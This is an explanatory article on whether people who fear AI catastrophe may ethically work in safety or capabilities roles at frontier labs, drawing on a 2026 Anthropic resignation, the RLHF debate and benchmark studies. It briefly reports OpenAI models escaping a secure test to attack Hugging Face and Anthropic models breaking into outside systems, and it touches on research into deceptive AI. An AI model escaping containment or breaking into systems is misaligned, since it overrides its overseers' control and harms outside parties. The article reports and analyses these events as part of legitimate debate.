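# The ethics of safety and capabilities jobs at AI labs, and the "missing mood" critique

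## Two Anthropic researchers who agreed about the danger and chose differently

Some people who think advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone work for the companies that build it. Many of them do safety work, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. Others do capabilities work, which aims to make the systems able to do more. AI researchers had argued among themselves for years about whether it is ethical for a person with such fears to take either kind of job, and in what frame of mind. The debate reached a much wider public in September 2026, when two Anthropic researchers agreed about the danger but made opposite decisions about their own work.

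On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement to Monday, but *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) gives Tuesday, and *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (The Standard, 2026) gives the 8th. Coxon had spent three years on capabilities work, first at OpenAI and since May at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a self-improving system does the research needed to build its own successors. Coxon fears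 that such a system could compress decades of AI research into months, before anyone understands what it has produced.

He also addressed the objection that people who really believed this would stop building. He wrote that many OpenAI staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to behave as responsibly as they would. In the thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon called it arrogant for a private company to accept the race on everyone's behalf. He argued that anyone trying to solve the safety problem at racing speed ought to be extraordinarily sure that there is no better course, and he thought there was one. In July a group of OpenAI models had escaped from a secure test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI research,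 and Coxon thought such shocks had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He did not resign. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* treats his reply as a sign that he finds the race argument good enough to keep working there. That is a natural guess, but the reply gives no reason for staying apart from his faith in the company's efforts.

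Samuel Marks, who runs an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior people tend to be more worried. He said they continue because of commercial incentives, and because they think they are racing less responsible developers who would misuse the technology or build it less safely. Current training methods, he wrote, can nudge an AI towards better behaviour, but none can do so robustly. Insofar as there is a plan, it is to make each generation of AI good enough at this training to align the next one better than people can align the present one. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down". In July, Marks and more than 1,100 other employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support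 tools for pacing AI development. He ended with his reason for staying: "I hope my work will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes."

A fourth researcher, Joe Benton, is an exception to the pattern of a capabilities researcher leaving and safety researchers staying. Benton, who had been on the British mathematical olympiad team with Coxon, worked on safety at Anthropic until late August, then moved to METR, an outside organisation that studies what AI systems can do. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that he too called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

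### Sincere safety work in a race

Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he told the Wall Street Journal that he found its efforts sincere, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr (*Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). But he argued that no company, however sincere, can responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down together. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

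The inadequacy claim is a prediction from incentives by Coxon, who had been at the company for four months and did not work on safety there. It would be weak evidence on its own, but Hubinger and Marks, who do work on safety there, support a good part of it by conceding that the central problem has no solution yet. That would be tolerable if there were time to find one, but Coxon's complaint is that a race uses up that time. The Next Web points to one case in which Anthropic had already given ground, when in February it abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. On the other side, the company said shortly before Coxon left that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict, and it had paused some of its testing after its own models broke into outside systems.

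Coxon has since put his effort into politics. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and within days of the resignation the heads of rival labs were calling for a slower pace. News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports that on 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that the companies were being extremely reckless and that the most advanced development perhaps needed some kind of slowdown. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he stood outside its San Francisco headquarters, where protesters were demanding a ban on models that can build their own successors. He told the AFP news agency that Anthropic should refuse to build them. He hoped to join a non-profit. He said safety research would be his ideal, "but I think there's not enough time for that".

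### What the labs are and who works in them

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI systems. The word "lab" dates from when small non-profits and university groups did much of this research. Anthropic, by contrast, went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Such a company builds a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which researchers feed the model enormous quantities of text, images and code. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this step. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* quotes a former colleague of Coxon's at OpenAI, who described him as "building the brain", which somebody else would then teach how to behave. Pretraining counts as capabilities work because improving it makes the model more capable.

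Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system behave as people intend. Alignment researchers train models to behave better and study why the training fails. Evaluation staff test what a model can do, and what it will do unasked, often by setting it tasks inside a sealed computer environment. One such team at Anthropic, led by Logan Graham, stress-tests models for threats to national security. The summer's escapes happened while evaluators were running tests of this sort to look for danger.

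Other safety jobs are closer to the product. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research until he too resigned, in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In his farewell letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, he listed among his achievements research on sycophancy, chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear, and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company put into use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for Anthropic, where he helps design Claude's character and the document that describes it.

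Anthropic's founding helps explain why someone who fears the technology would work there. OpenAI employees who distrusted their employer's safety practices left and founded Anthropic in 2021, on the theory, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman put it for CNN, that their approach was more responsible. The reasoning is that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever worried people do, and that it had better be somebody who takes the danger seriously. Individual employees add their own reasons, such as Marks's hope that his research lowers the odds of disaster.

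Coxon's path shows that the other reasons can be ordinary. While still at school, he had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how AI might escape human control. He believed in the danger, but he also thought AI was the most exciting opportunity on the planet, and he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one ever became necessary. His years at OpenAI felt to him like a warm-up.

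### How high insiders put the risk

Hubinger's figure is the most quoted of several. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the organisation AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI. The figure was 10% when the question specified a loss of human control over advanced systems. Writers on the subject use "existential risk" to mean roughly the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future.

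These estimates aren't directly comparable. Hubinger's is for the death of every human within ten years. Hinton's is for "catastrophe", and the survey questions included outcomes short of extinction and set no ten-year limit. Hubinger's claim is therefore much more alarming. The Next Web points out that none of these numbers is a measurement, that Hubinger gave a personal estimate about an unprecedented event, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some of them at practically zero.

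Critics go further and treat the warnings as advertising. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports their charge that the labs talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. The charge fits Coxon poorly, since he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. It fits Hubinger better in principle, but saying publicly that your employer has no plan for its central problem is a strange way to promote it, even if the flotation suggests that the statement did the firm no visible harm. This doesn't establish that 10% is the right number, but it is reasonable to accept that the researchers believe what they say. The ethical question depends on those beliefs, because it asks what a person who thinks the risk is that high may do.

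### Three answers about the two kinds of job

People who accept everything Coxon, Hubinger and Marks said about the danger can still disagree on whether a safety job at a frontier lab differs morally from a capabilities job there.

Some hold that whether a job at an AI lab is ethical depends on the role. People who make the models stronger add to the danger and people who learn to control them reduce it, so capabilities work is wrong, or at least needs a very good excuse, while safety work is permissible and perhaps admirable. Coxon had heard something close to this at OpenAI, where a friend tried to talk him out of pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. If this view is right, his mistake was the work he did in the three years before he resigned, and he could have corrected it without leaving Anthropic by transferring to a team like Hubinger's. The view depends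 on there being a workable line between the two kinds of work, and on safety work not ending up making the products stronger.

Coxon took his worries to his managers and considered a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, but decided against it because "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out. His remark fits the view that if a company is doing something gravely wrong, moving to another team there does not help. On that view, Hubinger and Marks ought to leave too, and Benton's move to METR seems the right kind of remedy because it puts the same skills to use outside the race. But Coxon was reporting a feeling. An argument for it would have to show that Anthropic does wrong by racing, even against companies it has reason to think are worse, and that a safety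 researcher's work contributes to that wrong in a way that makes the researcher answerable for it.

The remaining view holds that only the effects of the particular job matter, whether it is labelled safety or capabilities. It judges those effects by counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if this person takes the job and what happens if they do not. A safety researcher may do harm on balance if their fixes let the company sell a dangerous model sooner, and someone on a capabilities team may do good by helping to persuade the company to wait. Much also depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if this person declined it. Marks's "I hope" is a brief argument of this kind, because he justifies his job by forecasting what it will prevent. Coxon, the best-known defector, reasoned the same way in November when he set safety research aside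 for lack of time, so even his case does not rest on complicity alone. This view is hard to apply because it requires an estimate that nobody knows how to make well, and a person who wants the job has a strong motive to bias that estimate.

The September exchange also gave people reason to argue about tone. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport found the resignation less shocking than the replies to it. Hubinger had said publicly, in a few lines with an exclamation mark and a percentage, that his own field might well end up killing everyone alive. Some readers see that tone as a sign that something is wrong, and people who make the missing mood argument infer from such calm that the speaker has not taken in what he claims to believe. The question is whether people who coolly weigh the harms and benefits of these jobs leave out something that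 the danger demands. Deciding whether the jobs are justified does not settle this, because one could think that Hubinger should be in his job and still think that he should be horrified to be there.

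## Whether safety work can be told apart from capabilities work

If a safety job at a frontier lab is permissible and a capabilities job is not, a person choosing between them must be able to tell them apart. Coxon's old job in pretraining is easy to classify, since hardly anyone would call it safety work, but many other jobs are harder to classify. People sort them by the work's purpose, its output, or its effect on the balance between safety and capability, and these tests can give different results for the same job.

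In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give a clear version of the test of intention. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, and they deliberately include bias and loss of privacy among those harms. People worried about extinction need a narrower test, which counts only work meant to make a catastrophe less likely. But a project usually involves several people, whose purposes may differ. A researcher may study how models deceive because she fears extinction, while her employer funds the study because customers dislike being deceived.

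Sorting work by what it produces means asking whether it makes AI systems better behaved or more capable. A lot of work does both. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum post, argues that if alignment means getting a system to do what its maker intends, a chess program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. The post also mentions debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018 as a safety method. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too hard to check directly. The method also made image classification more accurate. One reader replied to the post that the line is "not fuzzy at all" if alignment covers only methods that keep working once AI is far more capable than people. That definition is sharp, but nobody can yet test whether a method meets it, and by Hubinger's own account Anthropic has no plan that does.

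Work passes the test of balance if it produces what *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that help a system's safety disproportionately compared with its other properties. Models get better at many things as they grow, including some that people count as safety, so a new model should be compared with an ordinary model of equal ability. The work makes differential progress if the new model is safer. Suppose an engineer who never thinks about extinction stops a model from obeying instructions that a hacker has hidden in a web page, while a colleague on the safety team who does worry about extinction invents a training method whose main result is a more helpful assistant. Judged by intention, the colleague does safety work, but the engineer may have done more to shift the balance toward safety. A method can also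 pass this test and still do harm if it makes each model a little safer for its ability but brings dangerous models sooner.

### Training models from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so if it is given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, since web pages do both. To turn it into an assistant, developers show people pairs of its answers and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people tend to prefer. Then they have the first model produce many answers and strengthen the tendencies that earn high scores. The first model learns to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests.

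Customers pay for the same habits. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended the research in Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He writes that he never expected the basic method to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and a system might behave well only until it is too late to stop it. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in how it might fail later. He wanted to get it working so that people would start on the deeper problems. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the outset instead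 of a simulation.

Christiano argues that researchers make progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that they learn more about a method's failures by building it than by predicting them. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, use the same parts as RLHF. In response to the charge that RLHF hastened the danger by making AI more profitable, he argues that it mattered little to revenue because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He thinks others would have developed RLHF anyway as it came to matter more. He also thinks it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and likens this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will resent taxes more. He expects that people would underestimate the technology for longer, and that progress would then come more abruptly.

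Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that this had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He pointed out that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good the models already were. He also doubted that nobody else would have done the work on RLHF, since the team that built ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning.

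Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of ChatGPT's effect than it first seemed. Later in the thread, Habryka estimated total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he could accept that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5% to a total that large. Christiano guessed that holding back its release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought each added dollar did more harm than the average dollar spent on AI, because more of the added money went directly towards general AI.

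Christiano's claim about imitation learning was challenged within weeks. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved so badly that one commenter called it "economically unviable", and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, the chatbot needed a safety technique to be a viable product. Other commenters suggested comparing two OpenAI models, one tuned by imitation on highly rated answers and the next by RLHF, though their pretraining data may also have differed. Christiano thought the gap between the two models was modest.

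Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano could claim no credit for its benefits either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, matters in itself. That is true of the harm as well, so the defence has to be that the head start helped safety research more than it helped the product. The exchange doesn't settle whether it did. RLHF was intended as safety work, but its results advanced both safety and capabilities. Whether it was good on net is still disputed, and Christiano denies that work on RLHF is automatically alignment work or good on net. He wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure.

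### Interpretability, evaluations, character and security

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly to catch deception that its behaviour wouldn't reveal. But Richard Ngo points out in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that the same techniques can draw more capable behaviour out of a model, for instance by adjusting its internal signals as it runs. He thinks sorting research by its impact is hopeless in general, because good research has effects beyond its original subject, as when Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles for all life. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and those who think the problem is harder are more likely to consider most existing research useless or harmful.

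Ngo would sort research by whether it focuses on the rare worst case instead of average performance, and whether it tries to understand the model's inner workings instead of just getting it to perform. Research that does both belongs at the alignment end of his spectrum, and scaling models up, which does neither, belongs at the capabilities end. Mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's internal computations, comes near the alignment end, while RLHF lies further from it. Most machine learning research is neither kind, because it improves performance on some narrow task. Ngo concedes that the placements are subjective. His best argument for focusing on the worst case comes from computer security, where secure systems rarely get built unless security is some team's main job. Work at the alignment end can still help sales, since a bank, for example, would pay well for an AI agent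 that never fails badly.

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities produces only information. If a team finds that a model can help design a pathogen, the company can hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards, but its other engineers may also learn what is now possible. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, another forum post, argues more generally that the value of a safety advance depends on who receives it and what they do with it. The problem is worse when researchers build an example of the failure they fear. Christiano favours building small laboratory versions of deceptive AI. A commenter objected that the most instructive version would share the abilities of the lethal system, so building it would advance capabilities.

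Carlsmith's job is to design a model's character. Some of that work, such as making the model charming, may only improve the product, since a steady and likeable assistant is easier to sell. But some traits don't improve as models grow. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models under pressure state things they don't believe. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. A designer who makes a model honest under pressure is therefore doing something that more computing power alone had not done.

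Security staff guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them has the model. The company would want this protection even if it saw no risk of catastrophe, so intention does little to distinguish this work as safety work. But guarding the weights doesn't make the model more capable, so this is the clearest of the hard cases when judged by what the work produces. The benefit still depends on the company being a safer owner of the model than whoever would steal it.

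### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues tried to replace arguments like these with measurement. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and they tested how far scores on safety benchmarks merely reflect general ability.

They arranged models' scores on 12 benchmarks of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, in a grid, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled the columns to have the same average and spread. Then they found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differed most. The capabilities score of model i is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores in its row, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. Among 26 chat models, this component accounted for about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks.

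Next the team ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, then computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the orders match and −100% if one reverses the other. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The team treated correlations below 40% as low. In the results below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

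| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Favouring neither group in simulated decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not repeating a user's own opinion back (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
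| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise these scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The strongly negative correlations are for problems that got worse as models became more capable.

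Whether a measure of calibration can be told apart from a measure of capabilities can depend on the formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so greater accuracy also improves the score.

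The study compares finished models, so it provides limited evidence about jobs. If a team used a new method to make a model more truthful without changing its level of ability, that would be real safety work, even though truthfulness benchmarks track capability. Ren and colleagues know this, but they report that researchers have tended to drift away from such controlled comparisons. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, rather than on those that larger models will probably solve.

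Later studies complicate the finding but do not overturn it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other benchmarks of the same kind, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One widely reported bias score behaved more like a test of reasoning. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were distinguishable from tests of whether it refuses harmless ones, and models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. The results held for models released both before and after October 2024. But a benchmark's scoring method often predicted its results better than the concept it was meant to measure did, so some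 of the apparent overlap between safety and capability may come from test design.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) also warn about small samples in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Two safety scores from benchmarks for AI agents seemed to show a strong trade-off in seven models, but it vanished when they had 18. One of the scores came from R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models on R-Judge's headline measure. So a better safety score is weak evidence that anyone has done safety work, and a link between safety and capability in a couple of dozen models may not hold in the next generation.

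### Remmelt Ellen's case against safety jobs inside labs

Benchmarks also don't measure what a company does with its researchers' work. Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner against the race to build general AI, made this his main complaint in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a post that seems to date from early 2024. He argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and that research into dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. He adds that managers can order safety researchers to do other work. He had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend part of their time preparing its Gemini model for launch, but said he couldn't confirm it. He also thinks safety teams give the labs credibility.

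His firmer evidence is about the companies: DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. These are signs of commercial pressure, but they don't show that a particular piece of safety research ended up in a product. RLHF, which he doesn't discuss, is a better example of what he fears. The plan Marks described, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, may be another, because an AI able to do good alignment research could probably do a good deal of other AI research too.

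Benjamin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied that a job in a lab can be the best step for some people, even outside safety. The article he pointed to calls the distinction between safety and capabilities research "extremely fuzzy" and says the record of predicting which areas will help safety is poor. It concludes that speeding up some capabilities may reduce risk. Ellen, who had taken this entanglement as a reason to avoid safety jobs, was astonished that the charity took it as a reason to consider capabilities jobs. Other commenters said that someone less worried would fill the post anyway, and that colleagues might listen more readily to a worried engineer than to someone whose job is safety.

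The charity's job board shows how hard it is to separate safety jobs from capabilities jobs. After Ellen complained about several listings, the charity removed one, for a software engineer on a lab's Human Data team, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Teams with that name usually collect the human judgments used in training, including RLHF. Critics of Ellen's overall argument can fairly reply that the fact that safety work can end up in products doesn't show that it usually does more harm than good. His point about reassignment is harder to answer, because a researcher can act on her good intentions only in the work her employer lets her do.

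### How much the label can bear

TW123, a pseudonymous forum user, suspects that people who argue about alignment and capabilities are often really asking whether someone is a good person for doing the research. If so, a job title isn't enough to answer the question. Ren and colleagues observe that research often counts as safety research merely because a safety team published it. Being on such a team is some evidence of good intentions, but weaker evidence about what the work produces. It is much weaker evidence about the balance between safety and capabilities, which is what matters most if the danger is as great as Hubinger thinks.

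Some work is hard to classify, but improving pretraining is clearly capabilities work, because its expected result is a more powerful model, however anxious the person doing it is. A safety job therefore still deserves a presumption in its favour that a pretraining job does not. That presumption should no longer hold if ordinary scaling would have solved the problem anyway, or if the main result is a product that sells sooner. If Coxon had moved to Hubinger's team, his work would have been more likely to help, but he would still have had to ask what Anthropic was going to do with it.

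## How much difference one person's job makes

A researcher who asks what Anthropic will do with her work is already reasoning as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. The consequentialist argument about lab jobs starts from the premise that, where extinction is possible, the chance of it matters more than anything else about the job. What she needs to know is the job's counterfactual impact on that chance. A company that loses one candidate will usually hire another, so she should compare her own work with a likely substitute's, and not with an empty desk. As a formula:

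net effect = risk if you take the job − risk if you do not

Suppose a person's work at a company would change the risk of a catastrophe by *h*, a substitute's work would change it by *s*, and the company would find that substitute with probability *p* if she declined the job. The net effect of her taking the job is then *h* − *p* × *s*, and a negative result means that taking it makes a catastrophe less likely. Replaceability depends both on how likely the company is to find a substitute and on how closely the substitute's work would resemble hers.

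### An invented example

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real job, but made-up numbers illustrate how the sum works. If one unit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, Hubinger's 10% is 100,000 units.

Suppose a safety researcher would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 in a million through her research, but raise it by 2 in a million by speeding up development, since safety work often improves the product too. If she declines the job, there is an 80% chance that the lab hires someone who would lower the risk by 4 in a million and raise it by 2. By accepting, she removes 5 − (0.8 × 4) = 1.8 in a million more risk than if she declined, and adds 2 − (0.8 × 2) = 0.4 more, so she lowers the risk by 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 in a million overall. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that is worth about 11,000 lives in expectation. This figure averages a minute chance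 that she saves everyone with the near certainty that she saves nobody.

Now suppose an engineer's capabilities work would add 6 millionths to the risk. There is a 90% chance that an equally good engineer would replace her, so her own contribution is 6 − (0.9 × 6) = 0.6 millionths. She also uses her position to argue for caution, which her replacement wouldn't do, and this removes 0.3 millionths. On balance she raises the risk by 0.3 millionths, or 2,400 expected deaths.

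The results so far fit the common view that safety jobs are good and capabilities jobs are bad. But suppose the safety researcher is well known for her fear of extinction, and her presence on the staff reassures regulators and recruits, which helps the company move faster. If this adds 2 millionths to the risk, and an obscure substitute would not have had the same effect, her job goes from lowering the risk by 1.4 millionths to raising it by 0.6 millionths, twice as much as the engineer's job raises it.

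| Assumptions | Change in risk from taking the job (millionths) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety job, as first described | −1.4 | 11,200 fewer |
| Safety job, plus 2 for credibility that only she would lend | +0.6 | 4,800 more |
| Safety job, plus 2 for credibility that the substitute would lend too | −1.0 | 8,000 fewer |
| Safety job, if her research removes 3.6 and not 5 | 0 | no change |
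| Capabilities job, as first described | +0.3 | 2,400 more |
| Capabilities job, if she is 95% replaceable | 0 | no change |
| Capabilities job, if the substitute would add only 5 | +1.2 | 9,600 more |

The answer is a small difference between larger numbers, so a modest error in any of them can reverse it. If the safety researcher's work is worth 28% less than she thinks, the benefit is gone. If the engineer believes she is 95% replaceable instead of 90%, she can conclude that her job does no harm, and no hiring manager could tell those two figures apart. This doesn't show that safety jobs are harmful, since different invented numbers would have made them look very beneficial. But a person can't use such a calculation to prove that her job is justified, particularly when she chose the inputs and wants the job.

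The example also leaves out what she would do instead, which belongs in "risk if you do not". If she could remove 2 millionths by working for an outside evaluator such as METR, the lab job is the worse choice by 0.6 millionths, even though it lowers the risk. People should compare a lab job with their next best option, but they often ask only whether it does good.

### Who would do the work otherwise

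A familiar defence of capabilities jobs is that thousands of people apply for them, so one refusal changes nothing. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) has a good reply. Hiring is imperfect, but a company probably offers the job to someone it judged better than the runner-up, and if the work is harmful, a better worker does more harm. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that a shortage of talent is holding the labs back. In that case, a new engineer mostly adds to the workforce instead of taking a place someone else would have filled. If the engineer in the example were only 50% replaceable, she would raise the risk by 2.7 millionths, nine times the original figure.

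Safety teams may be in the opposite position. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join one writes that far more people want these jobs than the teams can hire, and that it is unclear how much worse the next candidate would be. So the example may make both jobs look better than they are, because the safety researcher may be easier to replace than described, and the engineer harder to replace.

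An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defends taking a capabilities job on the grounds that one person adds little to the field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only a six-thousandth. The same person might learn enough to lead a new area of safety research later, which the adviser thought would matter much more. But a six-thousandth of an enormous harm can still be large. If capabilities research as a whole were responsible for a 10% risk, an average share among 6,000 people would be about 17 millionths, nearly three times what the engineer adds, though an extra person may well add less than the average. 80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's argument because people can use it to excuse unethical choices, but it doesn't claim that the argument is always wrong.

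The charity concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. Leaving it out is a sensible guard against self-deception, but it amounts to setting *p* at zero. The safety researcher would then lower the risk by 3 millionths, and the engineer would raise it by 5.7 millionths. The choice between the two jobs matters more when people are less replaceable.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

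Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 while agreeing with much of what its critics believe. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself causes this or plays an important part in it. He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem, and spending a year writing it up had made him more pessimistic.

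He went because he thought designing Claude's character might be the best way for him to help, and that he was unusually well suited to the work. He took seriously the objection that this work addresses the wrong part of the problem. Writing "do not take over the world" in a document is much easier than building an AI that obeys it, so most of the danger may come from systems that ignore their instructions. He replied that some danger comes from systems that follow instructions with unforeseen results, that the document's wording may affect how well training works, and that the document also matters for other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power.

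Carlsmith tentatively judged that Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, setting good standards for the industry and telling governments credibly when something is dangerous. He thought that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that they outweighed its part in speeding up the AI race. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that this thought experiment can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing elsewhere. He was also wary of any hope that depended on the company accepting crippling commercial losses.

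Carlsmith's case doesn't depend on that judgment. He accepted that, to a first approximation, a worker multiplies whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular job can push the other way. A recruiter who makes a company slightly bigger enlarges everything it does, good and bad, while a researcher who finds and publishes a way to catch deceptive models may work against the company's overall direction. Carlsmith thought that people like Hubinger were doing good at Anthropic, and that some people he knew were doing good at institutions he considered much worse. He added that anyone who thinks this of their own job has to look at the details and correct for bias.

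He also considered the argument that worried people should put all their effort into what he calls capability restraint, meaning slowing or halting frontier development, ideally by enforced agreement. He supported restraint but thought somebody also has to work out how to make the systems safe, since many proposals for a pause are meant to allow time for that work. Companies can also help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation.

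He said that he felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, and that joining conveyed this. He published his disagreements with the company partly so that nobody would infer a stronger endorsement. He had also agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He was trying to shrink the 2 millionths that the example assigns to the credibility a worried employee lends, but far more people will notice that a respected philosopher joined Anthropic than will read his reservations.

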